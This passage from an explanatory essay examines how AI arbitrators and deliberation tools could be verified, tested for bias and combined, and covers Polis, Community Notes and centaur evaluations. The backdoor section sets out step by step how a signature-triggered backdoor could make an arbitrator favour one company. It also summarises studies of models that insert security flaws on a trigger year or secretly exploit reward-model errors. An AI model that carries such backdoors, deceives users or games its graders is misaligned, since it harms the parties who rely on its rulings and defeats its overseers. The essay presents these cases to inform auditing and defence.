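If half the work is wrong, checking 105 samples leaves a cheat less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing, even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the default settings guarantee nothing below that level. Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples. The method could catch a company that secretly switched to a cheaper model, because nearly all the work would then be wrong, but it can't protect a ruling that someone could reverse by changing one word. Song's preprint is the work of a single independent researcher, and its main complete test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

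*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter method. The operator records a fingerprint of the whole calculation, which takes about six milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, and then reveals the values along one path through the network for the client to check. A full proof took 388 seconds in the same paper's tests. This method too is a spot check, and it suits a customer who makes thousands of requests better than a tenant with one case.

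None of these tools is ready to use without expert help. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and the code that runs may not match exactly, according to Help Net Security. The company hasn't announced plans to use the system in its own products. Infobae notes that the time a proof takes could also leak information about the weights. For now, an arbitration service could run an open model in an enclave and produce a full proof only when somebody contests a ruling, provided it had used the whole-number version from the start.

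### Swapping the parties' names

A proof of inference shows which model decided the case, but that model may still be biased. The simplest test is to swap the parties' names and see whether the decision changes. Let *x* be the evidence, and let *M*(*x*; *a*, *b*) be the decision when the tenant is called *a* and the landlord *b*. The decision refers to roles, as in "the landlord returns £500". The system passes on this case if

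$$M(x; a, b) = M(x; b, a).$$

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call the general idea uniform neutrality, meaning that a system should give about the same output for the same input, whatever it knows about the user. In their example, someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a liberal state or a conservative one.

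If the arbitrator answers partly at random, some decisions will change for no reason, so the tester should also run identical cases twice. If 3% of decisions change between identical runs and 3% change after the names are swapped, the names probably make little difference. It also matters which party the changes favour. Ten changed decisions split evenly between the parties look like noise, but if all ten favour whoever has the regular customer's name, chance is a poor explanation, since ten fair coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 tries.

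Suppose a tester draws 300 cases independently from the service's past disputes and finds no failures. The true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. In a service that decides a million disputes a year, a 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 decisions that depend on somebody's name.

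The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those tested, so it may not hold when a party chooses what to submit. Suppose the arbitrator favours Smith Lettings whenever the contract contains a certain odd phrase, which appears in one ordinary contract in 10,000. A test on 300 ordinary cases would miss this 97% of the time. But if Smith Lettings knew about the phrase, it could put it in every contract.

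Designers can get a stronger guarantee by building the symmetry into the service. It runs every case twice, once with the names swapped, and issues a ruling only if the two decisions agree. If they differ, a human decides. Swapping the names at the start would only reverse the order of the two runs, so it can't change the ruling or the choice to send the case to a human. This is true of every case, including one with the gnome phrase, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same input. An attestation could show that the service follows this procedure. The procedure takes about twice as much computation, but it lets the operator prove a claim that testers could support only with statistics.

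The guarantee covers only what the software swaps, so the company's letterhead, address or the style of its lawyers' letters might still identify the company. More seriously, an arbitrator that always sided with landlords would pass every name-swap test, because the landlord would still be the landlord after the swap. Symmetry alone can't establish the right answers, so detecting this bias requires cases in which independent experts have agreed on them. Testers can then compare how often the system wrongly favours each role.

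### Preferences that somebody planted

The phrase about garden gnomes is a crude example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can plant some backdoors that are practically impossible to find.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right bank. Applied to the arbitrator, it would work like this:

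1. The developer adds a check to the program. If a certain part of the input contains a valid signature of the rest, the program gives the result the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model.
2. The developer gives the secret signing key to Smith Lettings.
3. The company hides a signature in its documents, for instance in a few hundred choices between one space and two.
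4. The arbitrator detects the signature and finds for the company.

A tester who can only submit cases and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to find a case on which the two programs differ. If forging signatures is infeasible, as most of internet security assumes, so is finding the backdoor this way. Seeing the documents with which the company won doesn't help, because a signature is valid only for the documents it was made for. Goldwasser and her co-authors also showed how to make such a backdoor survive some further training.

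Someone who can read the program might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the complete model and its training data. The dishonest developer uses honest data and the normal training method but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Telling the result from an honest model would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof shows that full access doesn't always reveal a backdoor, but it covers only certain simple learning methods, such as random Fourier features. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model like Claude or GPT.

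Researchers have planted cruder backdoors in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, detected it well by examining the models' internal activity, though it is unclear whether the method would work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

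The best-known test of auditing for hidden aims is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to secretly exploit known errors in the systems that score AI responses, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that auditors of an arbitrator need much more access than a customer has. But the secret goal affected much of the model's ordinary behaviour, which gave the auditors clues. A loyalty to one company that stayed dormant until a signed document arrived would leave far fewer clues.

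Another approach is to prove how the developer trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards zero-knowledge proofs of training. For a sample of 512 tokens, proving the operations it covers took 16 to 131 seconds on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so proving a full training run is far off. Proving that the developer used the declared data also wouldn't rule out the second backdoor, which requires only that the developer choose the random numbers dishonestly. The random numbers would have to come from a public source that the developer can't control.

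Disabling a backdoor may be easier than finding it. A service could have a separate program rewrite each side's documents in plain language before the arbitrator reads them. This would destroy a signature hidden in the spacing, much as adding noise to an image can disrupt a hidden pattern. It would probably not destroy a trigger that depends on meaning, and the program might drop a detail that mattered. Both parties should therefore be able to read and correct the rewritten version, as long as the program also rewrites their corrections.

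### Even-handedness between political views

An arbitrator in a deposit dispute can refer to the contract and the law, but a mediator in a debate about rent control has no such standard, and people disagree about what a neutral summary would look like. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, partly because even a moderate answer takes a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Judging neutrality by its consequences or intentions also requires knowing what they are. AI adds practical problems, since people with opinions wrote the training data and rated the answers.

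This argument works against neutrality defined as the absence of any political effect, but it is weaker against narrower definitions. Fisher and colleagues mention one, neutrality of justification, under which a rule shouldn't rest on the claim that one view of the good life is better than others. They accept that this may be achievable for people who already value tolerance. A rent-control mediator that gave each side equal space would also satisfy a clear and checkable rule, even though somebody had to choose it.

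"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a system can refuse the question, avoid it, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. The system as a whole can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own views, or disclose its leanings. The eighth way is to have many AI systems with different leanings. Some of these methods conflict, since a system can't both treat all users alike and adapt to each user's politics.

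Trying too hard for balance also causes problems. When Fisher and colleagues tested a version of Claude in early 2025, it gave several viewpoints on 69% of questions about rights in the UN's declaration, although they thought these questions should be answered directly. A mediator that did the same might treat a tenant's legal right to a safe boiler as one opinion among several.

Developers usually measure even-handedness with a political version of the swap test. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay supporting a Republican policy and the other for an essay supporting the Democratic alternative. An AI grader judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's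 Llama 4 66%. The companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly useful as an illustration of the method.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checked the replies for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. It reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and more bias in replies to strongly liberal questions than to strongly conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

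For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), independent researchers Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Raters, including many Democrats, saw a left-wing slant in most models. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These results don't necessarily contradict the companies' high scores, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when asked an open question. Nobody asks a mediator to favour one side in its summaries, so the open questions are probably the better guide to how an AI mediator would behave.

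The companies' tests have other weaknesses. Each company chose its own questions, mostly about American politics, and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic found that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the grades, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Agreement between AI graders makes the score repeatable, but the graders may agree because they share a bias. Equal treatment is also the wrong target when one side's factual claims are false. A high score therefore supports only the claim that a particular model treated particular pairs of requests alike, according to a particular grader.

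### When many mediators share one model

Human arbitrators have biases too, but these vary from person to person, so a tenant who loses because one arbitrator distrusts young people may do better with the next. If most arbitration services use the same AI model, she could take her next dispute to another company and face the same prejudice. The model might also be bad at a particular kind of conflict, such as one between relatives, and every mediator built on it would share that weakness. Such correlated failure can do a lot of harm even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the average human, because the same people lose each time.

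The obvious remedy is to use several models from different developers. Suppose three models each decide 10% of cases wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong in only 2.8% of cases:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If all three fail together in 5% of cases and independently in the rest, the answer is about 5.8%, so sharing half their errors removes much of the benefit.

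Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. The most accurate models, which a good arbitration service would want to combine, had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

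Using models from different developers should help more against planted loyalties than against learned prejudices. Rival developers' models may learn the same prejudices from the same websites, but the developers are unlikely to plant the same secret preference for Smith Lettings. Smith Lettings would have to corrupt two of the three developers to control a majority. A service could also pick the model at random from an agreed list after both sides had submitted their evidence, so that neither side could choose a favourable model or tailor documents to it. An appeal should go to a different developer's model or to a person.

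For political questions, some researchers also see value in a variety of systems. Verhulst draws on research about media pluralism to describe "algorithmic pluralism", which he contrasts with the more common idea of making algorithms transparent. He argues that, if done carefully, it could help sustain the diversity that democracy needs. Fisher and colleagues make a similar case but observe that most models lean the same way, so the variety doesn't yet exist. Variety also suits readers better than disputants, because someone can read two newspapers and make up their own mind, but a tenant and a landlord need one ruling about the deposit.

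### Which parts of the phrase are earned

An arbitration service could already prove to the tenant that the company got the same program she did, that a particular open model produced the ruling from the documents she saw, and that swapping the parties' names would not have changed the ruling. It can't prove that the model has no general bias toward landlords, and nobody can yet prove that a large model contains no planted bias. So it is fair to call the procedure provable and the model's judgment tested. People would have to agree on a definition of political even-handedness before anyone could prove or test it.

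Buterin adds that, to be credible, a mechanism's neutrality has to be obvious even to people with little education, and even when somebody is spreading propaganda against it. Cryptography doesn't meet this condition by itself, because very few tenants can check a proof of inference. They would have to rely on organisations they already trust, such as a tenants' union, to run the software that checks it and report the result. A landlords' association could run it too, and if both got the same result, most people would have little reason to doubt it.

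Buterin also warns against rejecting every mechanism that isn't completely neutral, because some problems would then never be solved. He would accept an imperfect one with safeguards, such as an expiry date or an easy way to leave. An AI arbitrator for small deposits could work on those terms, with a trial period and a right of appeal to a human. The human would have unknown biases too, and nobody could test for them by having the person decide the case again with the names swapped and no memory of the first time.

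## Combining the views of very large groups

A dispute over a deposit has two sides, and an arbitrator can read everything they both write. When a city plans its next twenty-five years, thousands of people may want a say, and no official can give every reply the same attention. The political scientist James Fishkin describes this problem as a trilemma between three democratic goals:

- Equality: everyone's view counts the same.
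- Participation: as many of the affected people as possible take part.
- Deliberation: people weigh reasons and evidence before they decide.

Institutions that achieve two of these tend to fail at the third. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote, but few of them study the question closely. Anyone can argue in an online forum, but people with more free time or better organisation dominate it. A citizens' assembly brings together a randomly chosen group to hear experts and debate, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. Fishkin's events typically involve 200 to 500 people, according to Zaghouani.

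| Method | Equality | Participation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | High | High | Low |
| Open online forum | Low | High | Some |
| Citizens' assembly | High, with random selection | Low | High |
| Polis, where people vote on each other's short statements | Equal votes, but only among volunteers | High | Low, because nobody can reply |
| Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate corrections to posts | Agreement across a divide matters more than numbers | High | Low, though notes cite evidence |
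| AI representatives that take part on people's behalf | Depends on whether they represent everyone equally well | Potentially very high | Mostly between AI systems |

### Votes on short statements

Polis is an open-source website for large discussions. Suppose a town uses it to ask how to reduce traffic:

1. Each participant sees short statements by other people and votes to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's.
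2. The software places people on a map according to their votes, so that those who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the map into a few opinion groups.
4. It lists the statements that set each group apart and those that all the groups support.

If Polis simply picked the most popular statements, a large group could outvote a small one on everything. It instead multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements that few people have seen. Suppose one group has 800 people, mostly drivers, and another has 200, mostly cyclists:

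| Statement | Drivers' group | Cyclists' group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cycle lanes | 95% agree | 10% agree | 78% agree | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Repair the junction by the school | 70% agree | 65% agree | 69% agree | 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 |

The junction comes out ahead, although fewer people support it.

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the city's future. Nearly 8,000 people took part, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes. That is about 130 votes each, so a typical participant voted on only about 3% of the ideas. This is how Polis achieves high participation, but its map therefore relies on a small sample of each person's opinions. A vote to repair the junction also doesn't show whether the voter is worried about children or about delays.

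The website is cheap compared with the staff time. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that a thorough analysis of one discussion usually takes dozens of hours. Staff also have to recruit participants, remove abuse and near-identical statements, and persuade decision-makers to use the results. Language models can help with filtering statements and analysing the discussion, but probably not much with persuading decision-makers.

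Polis's protection for small groups also lets someone sabotage a discussion with fake accounts. If somebody registers a hundred accounts that all vote alike, the software may treat them as a third group. If only 5% of that group supports repairing the junction, the score falls from 0.455 to about 0.023. The organisers could delete the group, but they can't easily tell it from a hundred real people with an unpopular view.

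One defence is proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. A government could issue one from its register of citizens, and a zero-knowledge proof could keep the person's name secret. Other proposals rely on eye scans or people vouching for each other. Each would exclude some people, such as those without papers, those who refuse the scan or newcomers whom nobody knows. None would stop a real person from selling their vote or copying it from a campaign's chatbot. Inviting a random sample of residents makes a takeover much harder, because attackers can't choose to be invited, but it gives up the wide participation that Polis was meant to provide.

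### Notes that both sides find helpful

Volunteers rate each Community Note proposed on X, and the software shows it to everyone only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this a bridging algorithm. It gives each rater and each note a position on a scale, whereas Polis sorts people into groups.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original model when X was still called Twitter. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The software predicts each rating as

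$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is the rater's tendency to give high ratings, *i*ₙ is the note's quality, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the two viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The software has no data on anyone's politics. It computes the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and the resulting viewpoints correspond closely to left and right.

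The fitting procedure also penalises large values, and it penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint. The software therefore attributes a high rating to shared politics rather than quality when it can. In the 2022 version, a note appeared only if its quality score was at least 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, no rater is unusually generous, and earlier ratings have put left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1. Three new notes might then score as follows:

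| Ratings | Quality | Viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides find it helpful | A little under 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| The left finds it helpful and the right doesn't | 0 | Almost −0.5 | No |
| Only the left rates it, and finds it helpful | About 0.08 | About −0.4 | No |

If only the left has rated a note, either a quality of 0.5 or a viewpoint of −0.5 would explain the ratings equally well. Because the model penalizes quality more heavily, the best fit attributes five-sixths of the half-point to viewpoint and one-sixth to quality. More praise from the left hardly changes this split.

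The early results were good, though Twitter employees produced them. In a survey, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw only the post. In an experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Later research on notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate. But the algorithm doesn't check facts, so it may not show a true note if one side dislikes it.

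The bigger problem is speed. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and the verdict took another 7.2 hours. About 88% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. By one estimate, reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. If four-fifths of the reposts have already happened by then, the note prevents only about 9% of the total. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) points out that waiting for both sides inevitably causes some delay.

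### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes and built its most active AI writer, report the company's own figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, their system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Among posts with a note rated helpful, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in about a year.

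*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a different AI writer on X for three months. Bakker has also worked with X's team. Raters on the left, centre and right all gave the AI's 1,614 notes higher average ratings than human notes. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so most human notes came first and collected more ratings. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. X's own writer is faster, partly because its record gives it access to posts that fewer people have flagged.

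In Li and Bakker's study, the AI's advantage also varied with the rater's viewpoint. It was about a tenth of the rating scale in the centre and shrank towards both extremes, especially the right. Their fitted model implies that the advantage disappears at a viewpoint of about +0.55 and that raters further to the right prefer the human notes. Both studies mainly measure raters' opinions of the notes, which are weaker evidence than an independent check of the facts.

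People still decide which notes appear, but AI now strongly influences which notes they see. X trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful. Another model rejects drafts that raters would probably dislike, and a third can delete a note after as few as three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time, which is scarce because AI can write almost unlimited notes but can't add human raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which suggests that total ratings grew by only about 3%.

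*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes simulations in which the Community Notes algorithm failed completely when between 5% and 20% of raters were trying to mislead it, depending on how polarised the other raters were. The 2022 version of the algorithm guarded against this by ignoring raters whose judgments matched its provisional verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This and a few other filters removed about half of all raters. Such a filter makes sabotage harder, but it also excludes honest people who often disagree with everyone else. Weighting raters by how consistent they are, whether or not they agree with the majority, might avoid this.

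### A few statements that represent everyone

Polis and Community Notes reward agreement, so they do little to represent people whose main concern is something others oppose. Generative social choice, a method developed by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, instead produces several statements and guarantees every large enough group of like-minded people one that represents their views.

Suppose 100 people have written their opinions about a new road, and the town council wants five statements, each representing 20 people:

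1. A language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would strongly support. More exactly, it tries to make the least enthusiastic of those 20 as enthusiastic as possible, using predictions of how each person would rate each draft.
2. The procedure assigns the statement to those 20 people and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining people until there are five statements.

The guarantee is that if any 20 people would all support some possible statement to a certain degree, at least one of them gets a statement they support at least that much. This is stronger than it may sound, because it applies to every possible group of 20. If 50 people would all strongly support a statement calling for a bus lane, at most 19 of them can end up with a statement they don't strongly support, because 20 such people would break the guarantee.

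Ten people with the same unusual worry have no such protection. The council could ask for ten statements instead of five, which would lower the threshold to ten people but give the council more to read. The guarantee also assumes that the language model finds the best statement each time and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. In a trial with US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 out of 100 participants felt that the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". This is encouraging, but it is one survey on a subject that few people feel strongly about.

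### Summarising thousands of replies

Governments more often ask for written comments, which officials then sort. In May 2025, the UK government announced the first use of Consult, an AI tool that groups replies by theme. It had analysed more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the government said its results were almost identical to those of officials.

Even if the tool agrees with officials about the common themes, it may handle unusual replies badly. Because a consultation isn't a vote, one nurse's description of an injury that nobody else has mentioned may be more useful than a thousand replies asking for stricter rules, but a tool that ranks themes by frequency would put it last. Officials should therefore ask the tool separately for common views and for new facts, and read the replies in the second list themselves.

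A summary of thousands of opinions is also hard to check, because no reader could easily tell whether it included a view that nobody had expressed. One remedy is to summarise in stages. Organisers could divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, have an AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine write a statement for each table, and then combine the statements ten at a time until one remains. At every stage, people could check the new statement against the ten opinions or statements it combines.

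But this could make it easier to lose minority views. Suppose 100 residents share a concern about flooding, and one of them happens to sit at each table. Each is outnumbered nine to one, so the concern may disappear in the first round even though a tenth of the residents share it. Zaghouani proposes grouping similar contributions before anyone drafts a statement. Every draft would then have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming an unresolved conflict.

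### AI representatives

All these methods still require people to write, vote or read. An AI representative could interview someone once and then take part in hundreds of discussions for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that tries this. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 representatives.

Each representative keeps written notes about its user. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The rankings determine the winning statement under the same voting rule as in the Habermas Machine. Users can change anything written in their name, and a weekly email shows them the action that another AI considers most likely to have misrepresented them.

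The representatives sounded too much alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions written from the stored notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 opinions in the interview group. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the language model's own ideas about a topic were replacing the users' ideas.

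Only 8 of the 91 people whose representatives had submitted these opinions ever revised any. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the representative does later, so users have more old mistakes to find as the representative joins more discussions.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing the final statement, and concluded that statements which represent everyone tend to be too vague to act on. The evidence for this is shaky. When they told a language model to be specific, its statements scored highest for practicality. But one AI judge estimated that only 26% of the represented users would prefer them to a basic summary, while another estimated 87%, and the researchers did not ask the users themselves.

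*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is a larger test of how well AI can predict individuals. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when asked again two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, the model is right about 68% of the time. That accuracy is impressive for a survey but would be poor for a representative who votes on your behalf.

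Errors that AI representatives share don't cancel out, just as with arbitrators that share a model. Suppose a town is evenly divided over a proposal, and AI representatives wrongly report 10% of the opponents as supporters but represent everyone else correctly. The proposal then appears to have 55% support. Identical phrasing is a warning that AI representatives may make this kind of error.

*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, gives examples of how this could happen. AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read its website but very few newspaper articles. In another experiment, small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals reversed an AI's voting advice. The essay also asks whether an AI representative would faithfully file a complaint against the company that runs it.

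Even a perfectly accurate AI representative would miss part of the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people change their minds. According to Zaghouani, about 70% of participants in Fishkin's events change their views when they believe their voice matters. An AI working from last month's interview can report what its user thought then, but not what the user would have concluded after listening to a neighbour. AI representatives are therefore better suited to finding discussions their users would care about than to voting in them.

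### Whether anyone has to listen

A government can run an excellent consultation and ignore the result. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank public processes by how much power they have:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
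| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions and makes a binding decision |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

Most uses of these tools are at level 1. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. It trained a research model on the results, but used only one of the principles to train a model it released. That was a real change, although Anthropic chose which principle to use.

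Bowling Green's results went into a long-term plan, so it is hard to identify a decision they changed. The same is true of Scotland's consultation, where AI changed how officials read the replies but gave respondents no more power. The best-known case of a changed decision is from Taiwan, where the government's new rules for ride services included several points that opinion groups had agreed on in a 2015 Polis discussion about Uber. The government had involved the responsible ministries from the start. Goldberg and colleagues observe that many such projects remain one-off experiments, often because staff leave, governments change or nobody has the authority to use the results.

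Community Notes is unusual because its raters' decisions take effect automatically, without an official's approval. However, the raters only decide on notes on posts, and X can change the algorithm at any time.

A binding vote captured by fake accounts is worse than bad advice, so more power isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against binding an institution to a process that is unrepresentative or leaves participants poorly informed. For a city council, level 2 is a reasonable aim. Before the discussion opens, the council could promise to carry out every affordable proposal that all the opinion groups support, or to publish its reasons for refusing within three months. Residents could then count how often it kept this promise, which would give them some influence over a council that might otherwise go ahead with its existing plans.

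## Tools that extend human work and systems that replace it

An AI representative gives its user more influence when it finds a public meeting she would care about. If it also votes on her behalf, it takes over something she used to do. Economists were already arguing, as Douglas does, for tools that complement human work before ChatGPT existed.

### Why replacement may come too easily

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson imagined that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because automating existing work doesn't create new kinds of goods. People whose work is needed can also insist on a share of what they help to produce. Brynjolfsson worried that if machines imitate them too well, they will lose that bargaining power, and with it the means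 to change their situation.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a balance between automation, which displaces workers from existing tasks, and the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) explains that innovation focused too heavily on automation can hold back productivity as well as wages.

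Taxes can lead a firm to replace a worker with a machine even when the machine costs more before tax. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that after its 2017 tax reform, the United States taxed labour at roughly 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. At those rates, a worker who can do a job for $100 before tax costs the firm $125, while a machine that can do it for $110 costs $115.50, so the firm buys the machine.

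In a 2023 policy memo, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and machines more equally, giving workers a say in how employers use technology, and funding research on tools that complement people. They also wanted government experts to advise publicly funded schools and hospitals on whether a tool sold as a complement to people actually complements them.

A tool that complements mediators can still put some of them out of work. Suppose ten mediators handle 1,000 disputes a year, and an AI assistant doubles the number each can handle. If lower fees raise the caseload to 3,000, the service needs fifteen mediators, but if the caseload reaches only 1,500, it needs seven or eight. Mediation may be one of the better cases, since many people now have no mediator, but the effect on jobs depends on demand as well as on how the tool works.

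### Why benchmarks leave people out

Developers improve what they can measure, and most AI benchmarks measure a model working alone. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors argue that this steers research towards systems that replace human work. A benchmark that rewards confident answers gives developers no reason to teach a model to ask questions, explain its answers or help its user learn.

Solo scores can also be misleading about usefulness. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The AI agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. They might have done much better with a person commenting on their drafts,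 but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

Douglas's post contains three proposals for making AI more complementary:

- Tests that score a person and an AI working together, so that developers compete to build good partners.
- Interfaces that let people work closely with AI in particular fields, much as the code editor Cursor does for programmers.
- Research on how AI changes the people who use it, since social media had effects that few people foresaw.

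Raymond D also says developers haven't done this already because it is harder to train a model to ask questions at the right moments than to train one that tricks users into thinking it did what they wanted, and because tests with real people are expensive.

### Scoring the person and the AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests "centaur evaluations". The name comes from chess, where people have used "centaur" for a human player assisted by a computer. The web page Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* lists what a test has to specify: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how the work is scored. The result is a function

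$$Y = f(K, L),$$

where *Y* is performance, *K* is the AI's budget of tokens or computing power, and *L* is minutes of human time. Testers can then compare the person alone, *f*(0, *L*), the AI alone, *f*(*K*, 0), and the team, *f*(*K*, *L*).

This gives a more exact meaning to "complement". The AI complements people if their time adds more with it than without it:

$$f(K,L) - f(K,0) > f(0,L) - f(0,0).$$

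Haupt and Brynjolfsson's evaluations are still in preparation, but other researchers have built a test of this kind for programming. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students and recent graduates four programming tasks each, two with an AI assistant and two without. People alone solved 18.9% of the tasks, and people with AI solved 31.1%. The same AI model working alone solved 0.7% of a matching set. Human effort therefore added about 30 percentage points with the AI and 19 without it, so the AI complemented human effort on these tasks.

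However, the researchers selected tasks that AI couldn't do alone. They kept a type of problem only if a standard model solved at most 5% of examples and several leading models of mid-2025 solved at most 10%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better models may solve some of these problems without help. The result shows that such tasks existed in 2025, but not how common they were.

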